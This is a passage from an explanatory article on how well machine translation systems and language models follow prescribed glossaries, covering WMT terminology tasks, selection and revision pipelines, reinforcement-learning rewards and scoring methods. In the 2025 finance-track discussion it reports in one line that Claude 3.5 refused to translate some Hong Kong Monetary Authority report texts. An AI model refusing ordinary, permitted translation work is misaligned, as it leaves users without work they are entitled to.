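Guttmann and colleagues at the Polish translation company Laniqo combined prompting with the older method of replacing source terms with their prescribed translations. Given the entry *data provider → Datenprovider*, their program turns "In the Switch Data Provider dialog:" into "In the Switch Datenprovider dialog:". They tell the model in the prompt that some words are already translated and may need correcting to fit the context. They also list the original phrases, because the replacement can hide grammatical clues needed for inflection.

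With this method, when a prescribed term was identical or nearly identical to the English, the model treated it as untranslated text and translated it again. Guttmann and colleagues added an instruction that named the words to keep, which raised average term accuracy on their development data from 87.5% to 90.0%. Fine-tuning on sentences with terms inserted in the same way raised it to 91.6%.

### Filtering a large glossary

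A company's glossary may contain thousands of entries, so most systems split a document into chunks and include in each prompt only the entries that apply to that chunk. Liao and Melero's system selects an entry if its source term appears word for word or if the lemmas match, so a chunk that mentions *camshafts* still gets the entry for *camshaft*.

A glossary might contain overlapping terms, such as *consumption model* and *model*, and a simple search would find *model* inside the longer term. To avoid this, Grubišić and Korenčić (2025), in *IRB-MT at WMT25 Terminology Translation Task*, search for the longest terms first. When their program finds a term, it saves the entry and deletes the term from its working copy of the text. It then saves the entry for *model* only if the word also occurs on its own.

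After submitting their translations, Grubišić and Korenčić discovered that their filter accepted a term only if it had spaces around it. Chinese doesn't usually put spaces between words, so many entries never reached the models. A mistake at this stage is hard to repair later because a model can't follow an entry missing from its prompt. Yet Salmenkivi-Friberg and colleagues note that many studies skip the step and assume that the constraints are correct.

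Matching words also doesn't identify which meaning is intended. SAP's entries for *transfer* will pass the filter whether the sentence is about data, goods or phone calls, so the model still has to choose the right entry.

### Choosing among many candidates

A model that uses the prescribed term only some of the time will probably use it at least once in a hundred attempts. Guttmann and colleagues take advantage of this by generating 100 translations of every sentence. They sample the tokens at random, leaving out very improbable ones, and score each candidate with quality estimation and for term accuracy. Three candidates for the camshaft sentence might score as follows (the numbers are invented):

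| Candidate | Estimated quality | Term present |
|---|---|---|
| *Nie wyjmuj wałka rozrządu* | 0.95 | No |
| *Nie wyjmuj wału rozrządu* | 0.93 | Yes |
| *Nie wyjmuj wał rozrządu* | 0.80 | Yes |

The term check compares lemmas, so it accepts both *wału* and the ungrammatical *wał*. A program then removes every candidate that is *dominated*, meaning that another candidate is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. Here the version with *wału* dominates the one with *wał*. The two remaining candidates form the *Pareto set*, in which neither score can improve without a loss in the other. The program then picks the candidate with the highest term accuracy, which is the correct one.

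The last step gives terminology priority over quality, although Guttmann and colleagues present the method as a balance between the two. That step always selects the candidate with the most prescribed terms, however low its quality, and uses quality scores only to break ties. The method therefore comes close to hard control, but it fails if none of the 100 candidates contains the term.

On the development data, this selection raised term accuracy from 89.8% to 99.0%. It also improved the MetricX score, an estimate of translation quality that the final version did not use for selection. But chrF, which measures similarity to a human reference translation, fell from 68.3 to 66.5.

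Grubišić and Korenčić use fewer candidates and a different rule. For European languages, seven open models or model variants each translate the text. Three models then act as revisers, reading all seven drafts and writing new versions. To choose among the ten results, the researchers put the MetricX score on a scale from 0 to 1, where q = (25 − MetricX) / 25, and combine it with term accuracy t:

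TTQ = ⅓ × [ (q + t)/2 + √(qt) + 2qt/(q + t) ]

The three parts are the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means of q and t. The last two fall sharply when either score is low. With the invented scores above, the three camshaft candidates get 0.16, 0.96 and 0.89.

Under this rule, quality can outweigh a missing term. A candidate with three of four prescribed terms and a quality of 0.98 scores 0.86, while one with all four terms and a quality of 0.70 scores 0.84. The Pareto method would choose the candidate with all four. The better choice depends on whether the glossary is binding or only guidance.

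### Drafting and revising

A system can also correct a single draft instead of choosing among many. Jaswal (2025), in *It Takes Two*, built DuTerm, which combines two kinds of model. A dedicated translation model, fine-tuned on artificial sentences with tags around the terms, writes the draft. GPT-4o then receives the source, the draft and the required terms, with instructions to use every term and make the text fluent. In the camshaft example, the draft might contain *wałka* or the wrongly inflected *wał*, and GPT-4o might correct either.

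Revision can also undo correct terms, since an editor that improves the style may replace them. In Liao and Melero's system, a model rewrites segments with low quality estimates, but the software keeps an edit only if the estimate rises and term accuracy for the document doesn't fall.

Di Rosa (2026), in *Multi-Agent Orchestration for Terminology-Constrained Machine Translation in Industrial Localization*, describes a longer pipeline called AIDAterm, which the language services company DATAmundi.ai uses for its clients. It has four *agents*, which are language models with different instructions:

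1. The analysis agent reads a sample of the source and describes its field, audience and style.
2. The translation agent writes a draft using the glossary entries for the sentence.
3. The post-editing agent checks each term against the glossary and makes as few changes as possible.
4. The review agent checks the terms again, along with accuracy and fluency, and corrects what is still wrong.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes the draft and OpenAI models do the rest, on the theory that models from different companies are less likely to share weaknesses. Di Rosa tested six versions on the SAP sentences from the 2025 WMT task. The scores are averages across German, Spanish and Russian.

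| Version | What is different | Term accuracy | chrF++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | Basic four-agent pipeline | 93.9% | 74.7 |
| V1.1 | V1 with stricter instructions about terms | 97.5% | 75.1 |
| V2 | V1 without the analysis agent | 95.1% | 74.5 |
| V3 | V1 with one glossary for a whole batch of sentences | 71.5% | 71.4 |
| V4 | V1 with older models (GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 98.4% | 74.3 |
| V5 | V1.1 with the most reasoning in the review step | 99.4% | 75.0 |

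Prompt wording made a large difference to how well the models followed the glossary. Stricter instructions added 3.6 percentage points and extra reasoning another 1.9, with almost no change in chrF++. The older models followed the glossary better than the newer ones, which overtook them only when given both stricter instructions and extra reasoning. The analysis agent didn't improve the use of prescribed terms.

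The biggest change was a 22.4-point drop in accuracy when the agents received the terms for a whole batch together. Di Rosa suggests that the agents removed duplicates and conflicts from the combined list, and that some sentences lost their terms as a result. Ambiguity may be another cause. In this test, the glossary for a single sentence contains the translation that SAP's editors used in that sentence, so the model doesn't have to choose which meaning applies. With a shared glossary, the model has to make that choice, as it would with a real company glossary. The 99.4% result therefore applies to terms that somebody has already selected correctly.

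Di Rosa concludes that the architecture matters more than the models. The strongest evidence is that V4, with its older models, had a better combined score than any system in the 2025 competition. However, the best of those systems, which used a single reasoning model, had a term accuracy of 99.1%, and AIDAterm's advantage over it was mainly in chrF++. Di Rosa also ran GPT-5 alone with a batch glossary. Compared with that setup, V3 scored 2.9 points higher on chrF++ but 1.6 points lower on term accuracy. Di Rosa did not test a single current model with the stricter instructions and a glossary for each sentence, so it isn't clear that reaching 99.4% requires four agents.

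The pipeline uses about four times as many tokens as a single model. Di Rosa reports that it reduces the time people spend correcting terminology by 40% to 60%, which more than covers the extra cost.

### Rewarding the use of terms

Instead of checking every translation, a developer can train the model to follow glossaries more reliably. Liu and colleagues at Lingua Custodia, a French company, first fine-tuned their two small models on 10,000 sentence pairs per language, with terms in the prompts. They then used a form of reinforcement learning called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of translations for the same prompt, 16 in this case, and a program gives each one a reward R. The training signal for translation i is

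Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes translations with a positive A more probable and those with a negative A less probable. The model therefore learns what to avoid as well as what to write, as it does with the preference optimisation that Berger and colleagues used at SAP.

Lingua Custodia's reward gives equal weight to general quality and to terms:

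R = ½ × BLEU / 100 + ½ × (prescribed terms in the output / prescribed terms in the prompt)

The Barcelona Supercomputing Center, where Liao and Melero work, also entered a system trained with GRPO in the 2025 task. Its reward likewise combined glossary adherence and translation quality.

The table shows Lingua Custodia's results with the proper glossary. Quality is the CometKiwi score, which needs no reference.

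| Model | German terms | German quality | Russian terms | Russian quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, original | 55.3% | 0.798 | 42.8% | 0.804 |
| Qwen3, fine-tuned | 55.4% | 0.776 | 41.4% | 0.794 |
| Qwen3, fine-tuned + GRPO | 70.5% | 0.706 | 55.5% | 0.739 |
| Gemma 3, original | 55.6% | 0.789 | 40.1% | 0.803 |
| Gemma 3, fine-tuned | 55.6% | 0.792 | 39.9% | 0.804 |
| Gemma 3, fine-tuned + GRPO | 69.8% | 0.787 | 46.7% | 0.801 |

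Reinforcement learning clearly increased the use of prescribed terms. It lowered estimated quality considerably for Qwen3 but hardly at all for Gemma 3. Liu and colleagues recommend the Gemma version as the better compromise.

The reward handles inflection poorly because it counts a term only if the exact string appears. If the model writes the correct translation *Nie wyjmuj wału rozrządu*, which is also the reference, it gets the full BLEU score but nothing for the term, so R = 0.5. The ungrammatical *Nie wyjmuj wał rozrządu* has a BLEU score of about 30 but gets full credit for the term, so R ≈ 0.65 and training would favour the mistake. The problem goes away if the prompt lists the form that the sentence needs, or if the program compares lemmas.

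### Training on terms the model gets wrong

The table above also shows that ordinary fine-tuning barely improved term accuracy in German and Russian, even though the training examples had terms in their prompts. Liao and Melero found that the default translation already matches the glossary in almost half of possible training examples, which may explain this result. The model can get such an example right without using the glossary, so training on that example doesn't teach it to follow one.

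They discard these *easy* examples and keep only *hard* ones, in which the earlier release of their model, SalamandraTA, missed at least one required term. A model that writes *wałka rozrządu* by default would therefore train on the camshaft sentence if the glossary prescribes *wał rozrządu*, but not if it prescribes *wałek rozrządu*.

The researchers tested this by training the same seven-billion-parameter model six times. Every run used the same 682,431 examples of general translation and related tasks, plus 76,000 terminology examples from European Medicines Agency documents. Five runs each used a different fixed share of hard examples among those 76,000, and the sixth used a random sample of the unfiltered examples. The researchers again tested the models on the SAP sentences, which contain 1,589 occurrences of terms. None of the terminology examples were for translation from English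 into German, Spanish or Russian.

| Hard examples | German | Spanish | Russian | Average term accuracy | Average chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85.1% | 80.1% | 70.5% | 78.7% | 66.5 |
| 25% | 90.8% | 87.5% | 81.3% | 86.7% | 67.4 |
| 50% | 91.0% | 88.1% | 79.6% | 86.3% | 67.0 |
| Random sample | 93.0% | 88.3% | 84.1% | 88.5% | 67.1 |
| 75% | 93.0% | 89.9% | 84.3% | 89.2% | 67.4 |
| 100% | 92.3% | 90.9% | 86.2% | 89.9% | 67.2 |

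With the same amount of data, average term accuracy rose from 78.7% with only easy examples to 89.9% with only hard ones, a gain of 11.2 points (95% confidence interval 9.5 to 12.8). Translation quality, as measured by chrF, did not fall. The largest gain was in Russian, even though the terminology examples included no Russian, so the model must have learned something more general about using a glossary.

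The practical benefit of filtering is less certain. Few developers would train only on easy examples, so the random sample is a more realistic comparison, and it scored just 1.3 points below the fully filtered set. Liao and Melero find this difference statistically significant, but their test accounts only for the choice of test sentences, not for chance differences between training runs. Those differences may be large, since the random sample scored 2.2 points higher than the 50% run even though it had almost the same share of hard examples (about 52%). The study therefore gives strong evidence that easy examples teach little, but only weak evidence that removing them from a corpus like this one is worthwhile. The researchers point out that filtering should help more where hard examples are less common.

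The filter may also label some examples hard only because a word ending differs. It ignores differences in capital letters, punctuation and spacing, but not in word endings, so a default translation with the right term in a different grammatical case could count as a miss. This might help explain why the share of hard examples was about 63% for translation into Hungarian and Finnish and only about 33% into English, although the model may just know Hungarian and Finnish less well.

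For the public release of SalamandraTA, Liao and Melero added a second source of examples. They took medical terms that their model mistranslated and had Gemma 4, a newer open model, write parallel texts containing them. In the examples from the medicines agency, they also reduced the glossary entries to lemmas but left the texts unchanged, an idea Bergmanis and Pinnis had used five years earlier. Without reinforcement learning, the released model reached a term accuracy of 94.0% on the 2025 test, compared with 91.3% for Barcelona's GRPO system. Its other training data had also changed, so the hard examples may not explain all of the improvement.

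### Whether strict control harms quality

Researchers disagree about whether strict control of terms makes translations worse. The Finnish evaluation is the clearest evidence that it does, and Qwen3's loss of quality after GRPO also suggests this. Gebeşce and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from the Turkish system that forced dictionary terms into its translations, though that system may have used a different model from the system that outperformed it. Jaswal also writes that letting a language model handle terms flexibly gives better translations than strictly enforcing them.

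Jaswal's own results seem to conflict with that. DuTerm scored 48.1 BLEU in German with the proper glossary and 38.2 without a glossary, and its scores also rose with the glossary in Spanish and Russian. AIDAterm's stricter instructions improved term accuracy without lowering chrF++. Semenov and colleagues likewise found little trade-off between quality and term accuracy for most systems in 2025, although WMT's description of the 2026 task cites the 2025 results as a sign that the two are hard to balance.

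Part of the disagreement comes from the measurements. BLEU and chrF tend to rise with any glossary that contains words from the reference translation. A glossary of random words from the reference raised DuTerm's German BLEU score to 43.8, a gain more than half as large as the one from the proper glossary. These scores don't measure whether readers would find the text better. The Finnish study used human judgments, but it covered one language, and its termbanks often didn't fit the sentences.

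The word "strict" is also used for different methods. Constrained beam search forces a particular string into the text, whatever the grammar requires, while a strongly worded prompt leaves the model free to inflect the term and choose its position. The evidence of harm mostly concerns forced strings and unsuitable glossary entries, and the evidence of little or no harm comes from language models given correct entries for each sentence, so both findings can be true.

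Some glossary entries cause problems even for a model that inflects perfectly. Liao and Melero found that the Polish glossary for the 2026 task gives *klapa bagażnika* for both *boot lid* and *trunk lid*. A translation of "both the boot lid and the trunk lid" must therefore name the same part twice to follow the glossary. A human editor would drop the repetition, which would lower the count of correct terms.

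Hard control is still useful when exact wording matters more than style, as with trademarks. Salmenkivi-Friberg and colleagues acknowledge that with it the user always gets the requested term and can change the constraint if the result is bad. Work on guaranteed control has continued. Machine Translate's programme for WMT 2026 includes STRA-MT, a system by Velda, Hwang and Kim described in its title as offering "deterministic terminology control" for whole documents. The programme also lists a new entry from Tilde, with Bergmanis and Pinnis among its authors.

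## How well models follow a glossary

A glossary can raise a system's score either by supplying the right terms or by leaking words from the reference translation. To separate the two effects, the WMT terminology tasks compare the translations each system produces when given no glossary, the proper glossary, and a random glossary of ordinary words.

Semenov and colleagues built the random glossaries for 2025 from the test texts themselves. For each sentence, they excluded the terms and very common words such as "the", then drew as many of the remaining words as the proper glossary had entries. ChatGPT picked out each word's translation in the reference, and a program confirmed that it appeared there. A random glossary therefore shows the model part of the reference translation but none of the terms.

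Suppose a system gains eight points of chrF with the proper glossary and five with the random one. Only the three-point difference is evidence that terms matter, since ordinary words brought the other five. Even that difference may overstate the effect of terms, because the two glossaries have the same number of entries but not the same amount of text. The entry *consumption model → Verbrauchsmodell* supplies more of a German sentence than *want → möchten*. A model is also more likely to write *möchten* without help, in which case the entry adds nothing.

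### The tasks of 2021 and 2023

The first terminology task, in 2021, covered medical texts, including material on Covid-19. Systems translated from English into French, Chinese, Russian and Korean, and from Czech into German. The organisers gathered the terms semi-automatically from existing translations. The 2023 task added web novels and abstracts of computational linguistics papers, and covered the pairs Chinese–English, English–Czech and German–English. Each translation direction had its own kind of text, so an apparent difference between languages could be a difference between novels and medical reports.

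The 2023 task also introduced the comparison between proper and random glossaries. Glossaries improved translation quality, but an equivalent amount of other information from the reference improved it about as much. Semenov and colleagues write that this result challenged the usual assumption that terms are central to the meaning of a text.

Terms may still matter to readers. A correct *möchten* doesn't help a German SAP user looking for the *Verbrauchsmodell*, but a score based on matching words gives the two words similar weight. The result mainly shows that an overall quality score is a poor measure of how well a system follows a glossary, which is why the organisers also count the terms separately.

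### Software sentences in 2025

The 2025 task drew more than 20 submissions, three times as many as in 2023. Its sentence-level track used SAP's software documentation, with 500 test items for translation from English into each of German, Spanish and Russian. The table shows average scores for seven of the systems. Term accuracy is the share of source terms whose prescribed translation appears in the output, in any inflected form that the program recognises. chrF++ is a version of chrF that also counts matching words and pairs of words.

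| System | chrF++, no glossary | chrF++, random | chrF++, proper | Term accuracy, random | Term accuracy, proper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-term-guide | 63.6 | 68.1 | 71.0 | 49.2% | 99.1% |
| DuTerm | 61.6 | 66.4 | 70.1 | 46.6% | 98.2% |
| MeGuMa | 58.9 | 64.5 | 67.2 | 46.7% | 97.4% |
| CommandA-WMT | 60.7 | 63.7 | 65.9 | 45.8% | 79.9% |
| BIT | 66.5 | 65.7 | 63.7 | 80.5% | 97.0% |
| Laniqo | 55.0 | 60.2 | 61.7 | 42.7% | 99.3% |
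| LC-primary | 57.5 | 61.0 | 61.4 | 38.6% | 70.2% |

DuTerm is Jaswal's two-stage system, MeGuMa is by Grubišić and Korenčić, and LC-primary is by Lingua Custodia. The o3-term-guide entry is presumably OpenAI's reasoning model o3 with a prompt that explains which terms to use.

With the proper glossary, o3-term-guide used 99.1% of the prescribed terms. With the random glossary it used 49.2%, which is roughly how often its default translation was already right. The proper glossary therefore corrected about 98% of the terms the system would otherwise have missed, assuming it spoiled none of the others. By the same calculation, it corrected only about half of the terms LC-primary would have missed. More than half of LC-primary's 70% accuracy was there without the glossary.

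The random condition can also show that a glossary had no effect. CurTermNLLB, a small dedicated translation model, improved from 31.7% to 79.0% in German but only from 32.6% to 34.6% in Russian. Systran-ft, a commercial system that a team fine-tuned on software texts, apparently did not use the glossaries, since its chrF++ score was the same in all three conditions and its term accuracy was the same with both glossaries.

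The chrF++ columns show that most of the improvement in quality for o3-term-guide and LC-primary came from the leak. With the proper glossary, o3-term-guide gained 7.4 points and LC-primary gained 3.9. With random words, they still gained 4.5 and 3.5. Semenov and colleagues found that proper terms helped the strongest systems more than random words did, while weaker systems showed no clear difference. One likely reason is that the weaker systems used fewer of the terms. The systems behind the 2023 result may have been too poor at following a glossary to benefit from a proper one.

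BIT's results don't fit this pattern. BIT is an eight-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 that its team trained by reinforcement learning to use prescribed terms. With the random glossary it averaged 80.5%, while no other system that entered all three languages averaged above 55%. The high average comes from German (97.4%) and Russian (96.5%), while its Spanish score was an ordinary 47.5%.

Semenov and colleagues report these figures without explaining them. In German and Russian, BIT's chrF++ score with the random glossary is identical to its score with no glossary, which suggests that the same translations appear under both labels. A model is unlikely to guess 97% of terms that other models guess half the time, so those translations probably came from a run with the proper glossary. A file mix-up is the most likely explanation, but the published scores can't confirm it. Such a mix-up would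 not change the official ranking, which uses only the proper glossary condition.

### Ranking systems on two scores

A system can raise its term accuracy while translating the rest of the sentence less well, so the organisers rank systems on chrF++ and term accuracy together. They use *Pareto ranking*, which compares whole systems by the same rule that Guttmann and colleagues use to compare candidate translations. Systems that no other system dominates share first place. The organisers then remove these systems and repeat the comparison to find second place, and so on.

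In 2025, o3-term-guide and Laniqo shared first place, DuTerm came second, and MeGuMa shared third place with Erlendur, a system built around a prompted language model. DuTerm scored 70.1 on chrF++ and 98.2% on terms. Both scores were lower than o3-term-guide's but higher than those of every system ranked below DuTerm.

This method avoids having to decide how many points of chrF++ a correct term is worth, but it lets a tiny lead on one score outweigh a huge deficit on the other. Laniqo and o3-term-guide were both winners, although Laniqo led by only 0.2 percentage points on term accuracy, or about three of the 1,589 terms in the test. On chrF++ it was 9.3 points behind, and eleven systems did better. Few clients would regard the two as equals on that basis, though chrF++ may exaggerate Laniqo's weakness. Guttmann and colleagues found that their way of selecting candidates lowered chrF while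 improving another estimate of quality.

### Finance reports in 2025

Four teams took part in the document-level track, which used the Hong Kong Monetary Authority's annual reports in English and Traditional Chinese. As a baseline, the organisers gave GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, the document and the complete dictionary in one long prompt. Terms recur in documents, so the score gives partial credit when a prescribed translation appears less often than its source term.

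| System | English→Chinese, random | English→Chinese, proper | Chinese→English, random | Chinese→English, proper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommandA-WMT | 52.1% | 78.9% | 65.4% | 88.3% |
| MeGuMa | 43.9% | 96.6% | 51.5% | 62.4% |
| Erlendur | 60.1% | 85.4% | 69.6% | 71.9% |
| STITCH | 39.5% | 70.9% | 54.4% | 74.8% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 37.6% | 51.6% | 50.0% | 57.9% |

Averaged over both directions, the four entries scored between 72.8% and 83.6% with the proper glossary, and the baseline scored 54.7%. CommandA-WMT and Erlendur tied for first in the Pareto ranking. For Chinese into English, the proper glossary raised Erlendur's accuracy by only 2.3 points over the random one, so most of the terms it translated correctly did not depend on the glossary.

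Semenov and colleagues conclude that systems often fall short when they must translate many terms over a long text. The drop from the sentence-level scores looks like strong support, but the two tracks also differ in subject, languages and scoring. Even the four systems that took part in both tracks don't make a clean comparison:

- CommandA-WMT did slightly better on documents (83.6%) than on sentences (79.9%).
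- Erlendur fell from 92.9% to 78.7%, but its team had changed the underlying model. Claude 3.5 refused to translate some of the finance texts, so the team used GPT-4.1 instead.
- MeGuMa fell from 97.4% to 79.5%, entirely because of Chinese into English. This was the system whose glossary filter missed many Chinese terms.
- GPT-4.1-nano fell from 90.7% to 54.7% with the same kind of prompt in both tracks.

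The baseline is the best evidence that long documents with long glossaries are harder, at least for a small model. MeGuMa's results point to a different problem, which arose when the software searched the glossary, before the models received any entries. MeGuMa used 96.6% of the prescribed terms in Chinese, where its filter worked, and 62.4% in English, where the filter didn't. The models could follow the entries they received.

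### Polish, Basque and sample translations in 2026

The 2026 task dropped the sentence-level track, where the best systems were already nearly perfect. Track 1 kept the format of the finance test, with documents of about 2,000 words and a dictionary for the whole collection. Systems translated engineering texts from Spanish into Basque, and engineering and medical texts from English into Polish.

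Liao and Melero give the official scores with the proper glossary for the eight of 22 submissions that used the largest share of prescribed terms. The task's software reduced words to their dictionary forms before counting, so a term with a correct Polish ending did not count as a miss.

| System | Polish terms | Basque terms | Average terms | Average chrF++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 93.6% | 99.1% | 96.4% | 100.0 |
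| Agentic-OPUS | 95.4% | 96.0% | 95.7% | 75.3 |
| COZY-flash | 94.4% | 96.3% | 95.4% | 74.4 |
| HW-TSC | 95.8% | 94.8% | 95.3% | 73.8 |
| Cozy | 93.6% | 96.4% | 95.0% | 75.6 |
| Agentic-Sonnet | 95.2% | 94.3% | 94.7% | 73.1 |
| TaT | 97.2% | 91.7% | 94.5% | 73.7 |
| SalamandraTA | 93.2% | 95.2% | 94.2% | 74.6 |
| CUNI-UFAL | 91.6% | 95.2% | 93.4% | 74.4 |

The leading system, Agentic-OPUS, averaged 95.7%, just below the human reference at 96.4%. In Basque, every system used fewer prescribed terms than the human translation did, but in Polish, five of the eight used more.

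That doesn't make the five systems better translators, because some glossary entries give two English names, such as *boot lid* and *trunk lid*, the same Polish translation, and a translator who avoids the repetition loses points. TaT had the highest Polish term score of the eight and the lowest Polish chrF++ score. It may have followed the glossary too literally, though other weaknesses could also explain this result. Above about 94% in Polish, a higher term score is not clearly an improvement.

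Document-level scores were much higher than in 2025, but the languages, subjects and scoring method had all changed, so the difference doesn't directly measure progress. The results do show that a system can follow a large glossary in a long document almost as closely as a human translator does.

Track 2 removes the glossary. According to WMT (2026), systems instead receive sample sentences or paragraphs with their translations, and must translate new documents with the same terms and in the same style. Teams can extract a glossary from the samples or put the samples in the prompt. The track includes the two Track 1 language pairs and finance texts from Traditional Chinese into English. Many clients similarly have years of old translations but no glossary.

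In the published example, the sample sentence translates "with a camshaft" as *za pomocą wału rozrządu*, where the grammar requires the genitive. One of the new sentences contains the phrase "machined into the camshaft", and the reference translates "into the camshaft" as *w wale rozrządu*. A system must recognise *camshaft* as a term, find the matching words in the Polish sample, work out that they are a form of *wał rozrządu*, and produce a form that the sample doesn't contain. If it doesn't recognise the term, its ability to follow instructions won't help.

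Machine Translate lists the findings paper for the 2026 task, by Charkiewicz and colleagues, with the subtitle *The Hard Part is Finding the Terms, Not Using Them*. Finding the terms is a difficulty in Track 1 too. Liao and Melero point out that in 2025 the SAP sentences came with their own entries, so every missed term was a failure to follow the glossary. In 2026 a system had to search a glossary for the whole collection. When a term is missed, the final score doesn't show whether the search failed to match an inflected word or the model ignored the entry.

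### The case for a stress test

A *stress test* is a task that puts several abilities under strain at once and exposes failures that easier tests hide. The case for using glossary translation to stress-test language models rests on three premises:

1. A glossary requires words that the model would not choose by default, so following it takes more than fluency.
2. A program can check whether the model complied.
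3. In a long document, the model must keep complying while it also attends to meaning, grammar and style.

If all three are true, a low score reveals a weakness that is easy to miss in fluent prose, and a high score shows that a model can follow many small instructions for a long time, even though they go against its defaults.

On the SAP sentences, o3-term-guide's default translation already matched the glossary for about half the terms, so only the other half tested whether it followed the glossary. The share of terms that conflicted with its defaults was probably high for a glossary, because the organisers had selected terms that SAP's editors had corrected. A glossary of standard medical terms might hardly conflict with a strong model's defaults at all, and a nearly perfect score on it would then be little evidence that the model follows glossaries.

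A test can guarantee a conflict by using a deliberately wrong glossary. *GLOSS-MT* (2026) does this for a system that translates English into Asante Twi, a language of Ghana, with a dictionary that users can edit. The same model translates each passage with the usual dictionary, with none, and with a "swap" dictionary that gives every phrase a real Twi term for a different phrase. This is like the car manual's glossary translating *camshaft* as *koło stalowe*, a steel wheel. The swapped term must not occur in the source or the other two translations, so if it appears in the swap translation, it can only have come from the dictionary.

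The evaluation then measures how many swapped terms appear and how many of the original terms remain. The main test has 300 passages of three Bible verses each, with 2,766 dictionary terms. Swapping terms measures compliance more cleanly than WMT's random glossary, which mostly lists words that a model would write anyway. But a model can get full marks for a translation that makes no sense, and one that recognised a swapped entry as a mistake and ignored it would score badly, although many clients would prefer that.

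Compliance with a glossary is easier to check than compliance with most other instructions to a language model. A program can search for a term such as *Verbrauchsmodell*, but it cannot reliably decide whether a text is "clear and professional". In the Polish results, such a search counts 6.4% of the terms as missing even from a human translation. It can therefore separate a compliance rate of 70% from one of 95%, but is too imprecise to show whether 97% is better than 94%. Quality also needs a separate score, because a system could pass the check by adding a list of terms to the end of a bad translation.

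The claim about persistence has the weakest support. GPT-4.1-nano did far worse on finance documents than on software sentences, but the cause could be text length, dictionary size, or the change of subject and language. The available scores don't show whether models follow the glossary less closely towards the end of a document, as they would if they were losing persistence.

The leading systems, however, translated terms more consistently in the finance documents than in the software sentences. Semenov and colleagues suggest that a model working on a document can copy its earlier translations. A long text may therefore help a model repeat both correct and incorrect term choices.

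Di Rosa's batch experiment gives better evidence about the effect of glossary size, because term accuracy fell sharply when a whole batch of SAP sentences shared one glossary. Both runs used the same sentences, so harder texts can't explain the drop. The result suggests that finding and choosing the right entry is harder for models than continuing to apply it.

### Whether the scores measure models or pipelines

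Most of the leading entries are systems built around one or more models. DuTerm combines two models, MeGuMa chooses among ten translations, and Laniqo generates a hundred. Of the thirteen papers by teams in the 2026 task, four describe an agentic system or a pipeline in their titles. Software around the model may find the terms, check the output and reject bad drafts. A high score then shows that engineers can build a reliable system, but not that a language model follows instructions reliably.

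The software can even remove the difficulty that the test is meant to create. SalamandraTA, for example, gives its model one chunk of a document at a time, with only the matching glossary entries. Its score of 94.2% is good for a system built on a seven-billion-parameter model. But the model never had to handle a whole document or a whole glossary, so the score is weak evidence that it can keep following a glossary throughout a long document.

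This is a serious objection to treating the WMT ranking as a ranking of models, but the same material can still be used to test them. One of the two winners on the SAP sentences in 2025 was apparently just a prompted model, and the GPT-4.1-nano baseline shows what one model does with a plain prompt and the whole dictionary. *North Small Translate* applies this approach to several models, giving each one the WMT25 texts and glossaries in all five translation directions. When all the models work under the same conditions, differences between their scores are much better evidence about the models.

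A fixed prompt isn't perfectly neutral, since stricter wording alone raised term accuracy in Di Rosa's tests. A careful comparison would try several prompts.

### Public texts and model-made glossaries

The 2025 test texts come from SAP's public help pages and from the Hong Kong reports, which are online in both languages from 2015 onwards. The organisers withheld the SAP test references until after the deadline, but a model could have been trained on the original pages and might then produce the right terms from memory.

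Memorization can't explain the main result on the SAP sentences. A model that remembered SAP's translations would have used SAP's terms even without the proper glossary, but o3-term-guide scored only 49.2% in the random condition, compared with 99.1% in the proper one. Memorization should raise both scores and narrow the gap between them. The random condition was designed to detect leaks from the glossary, but it also partly controls for leaks from training.

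The protection is weaker for the finance reports. Erlendur translated 69.6% of the Chinese terms correctly with the random glossary. It may have memorised the reports, or learned the official English names of Hong Kong's institutions from the many other texts that use them. Either way, fewer terms were left to test whether it would follow the glossary. A swap dictionary would solve this problem, because its translations don't appear in any existing text and a model can't have memorised them.

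Another weakness of the finance glossary is that a language model helped to make it. The organisers gave GPT-4.1 each report chapter in both languages and asked it to find the terms and pair them. Two organisers then checked the list independently. The Monetary Authority publishes its own glossaries, but the English and Chinese lists differ in length and order, so the organisers could not easily match them.

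The prescribed translations come from the published reports, but GPT-4.1 influenced which phrases counted as terms. The reviewers mostly deleted general names such as "Hong Kong" and "US dollar". If GPT-4.1 missed a specialised term and the reviewers did not add it, the test does not cover that term. Other models may well have trouble recognising the same terms, so the glossary could make the test too easy.

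It could also favour OpenAI's models, but the scores show no sign of this. Erlendur, which used GPT-4.1 for the finance texts, had a lower average term accuracy than CommandA-WMT, and GPT-4.1-nano came last. The SAP glossary doesn't have this problem because its entries come from a dictionary the company maintains.

### When a test becomes too easy

Four systems exceeded 97% on the SAP sentences in 2025, and Di Rosa's pipeline later reached 99.4%. When scores are this high, a few ambiguous entries or counting mistakes can change the ranking of the top systems. Semenov and colleagues call sentence-level terminology translation "a rather artificial task" that is too easy for modern systems. The task can still identify weak systems, including small models that miss three terms in ten.

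Track 1 of the 2026 task may already be close to the same point. Only 2.3 percentage points separate the first system from the eighth, and the human reference is 0.7 points above the first. That leaves little room for a higher score to mean a better translation. Teams can submit new versions to the organisers' online leaderboard until the end of 2026, so the gap may narrow further.

Current systems can use nearly all the prescribed terms when they have an explicit dictionary, a good search and enough checking. Saturation under these conditions would not mean that terminology is solved. Harder tests would remove some of this help, for instance by giving one model a whole document and a full company glossary in a single prompt, with several entries for words like *transfer*. Track 2 provides no dictionary, so a system must work out the client's terms before it can use them.

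## Counting correct and consistent terms

WMT's term accuracy scores come from programs that search each translation for the prescribed terms, so they depend on the rules of the search.

### Term accuracy in sentences and documents

For the single sentences in the 2025 task, Semenov and colleagues gave each glossary entry a yes or a no. If the source term occurs in the sentence, the program checks whether the target term occurs anywhere in the translation. Over the whole test,

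term accuracy = entries whose target term is in the translation / entries whose source term is in the sentence

This works well enough for a short sentence with one or two entries. In a document, a term may occur twenty times, and a single correct translation would earn full credit for all of them. For documents, the program therefore compares how often the two terms occur. The score for term t in one document is

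aₜ = min( target occurrences / source occurrences, 1 )

and a system's term accuracy is the average of these scores over all terms and documents. Where the glossary lists several targets for a term, the program adds their occurrences together.

The following example uses a passage from an invented repair manual and a glossary with three entries: *camshaft → wał rozrządu*, *cam → krzywka* and *valve → zawór*.

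| | English | Polish translation |
|---|---|---|
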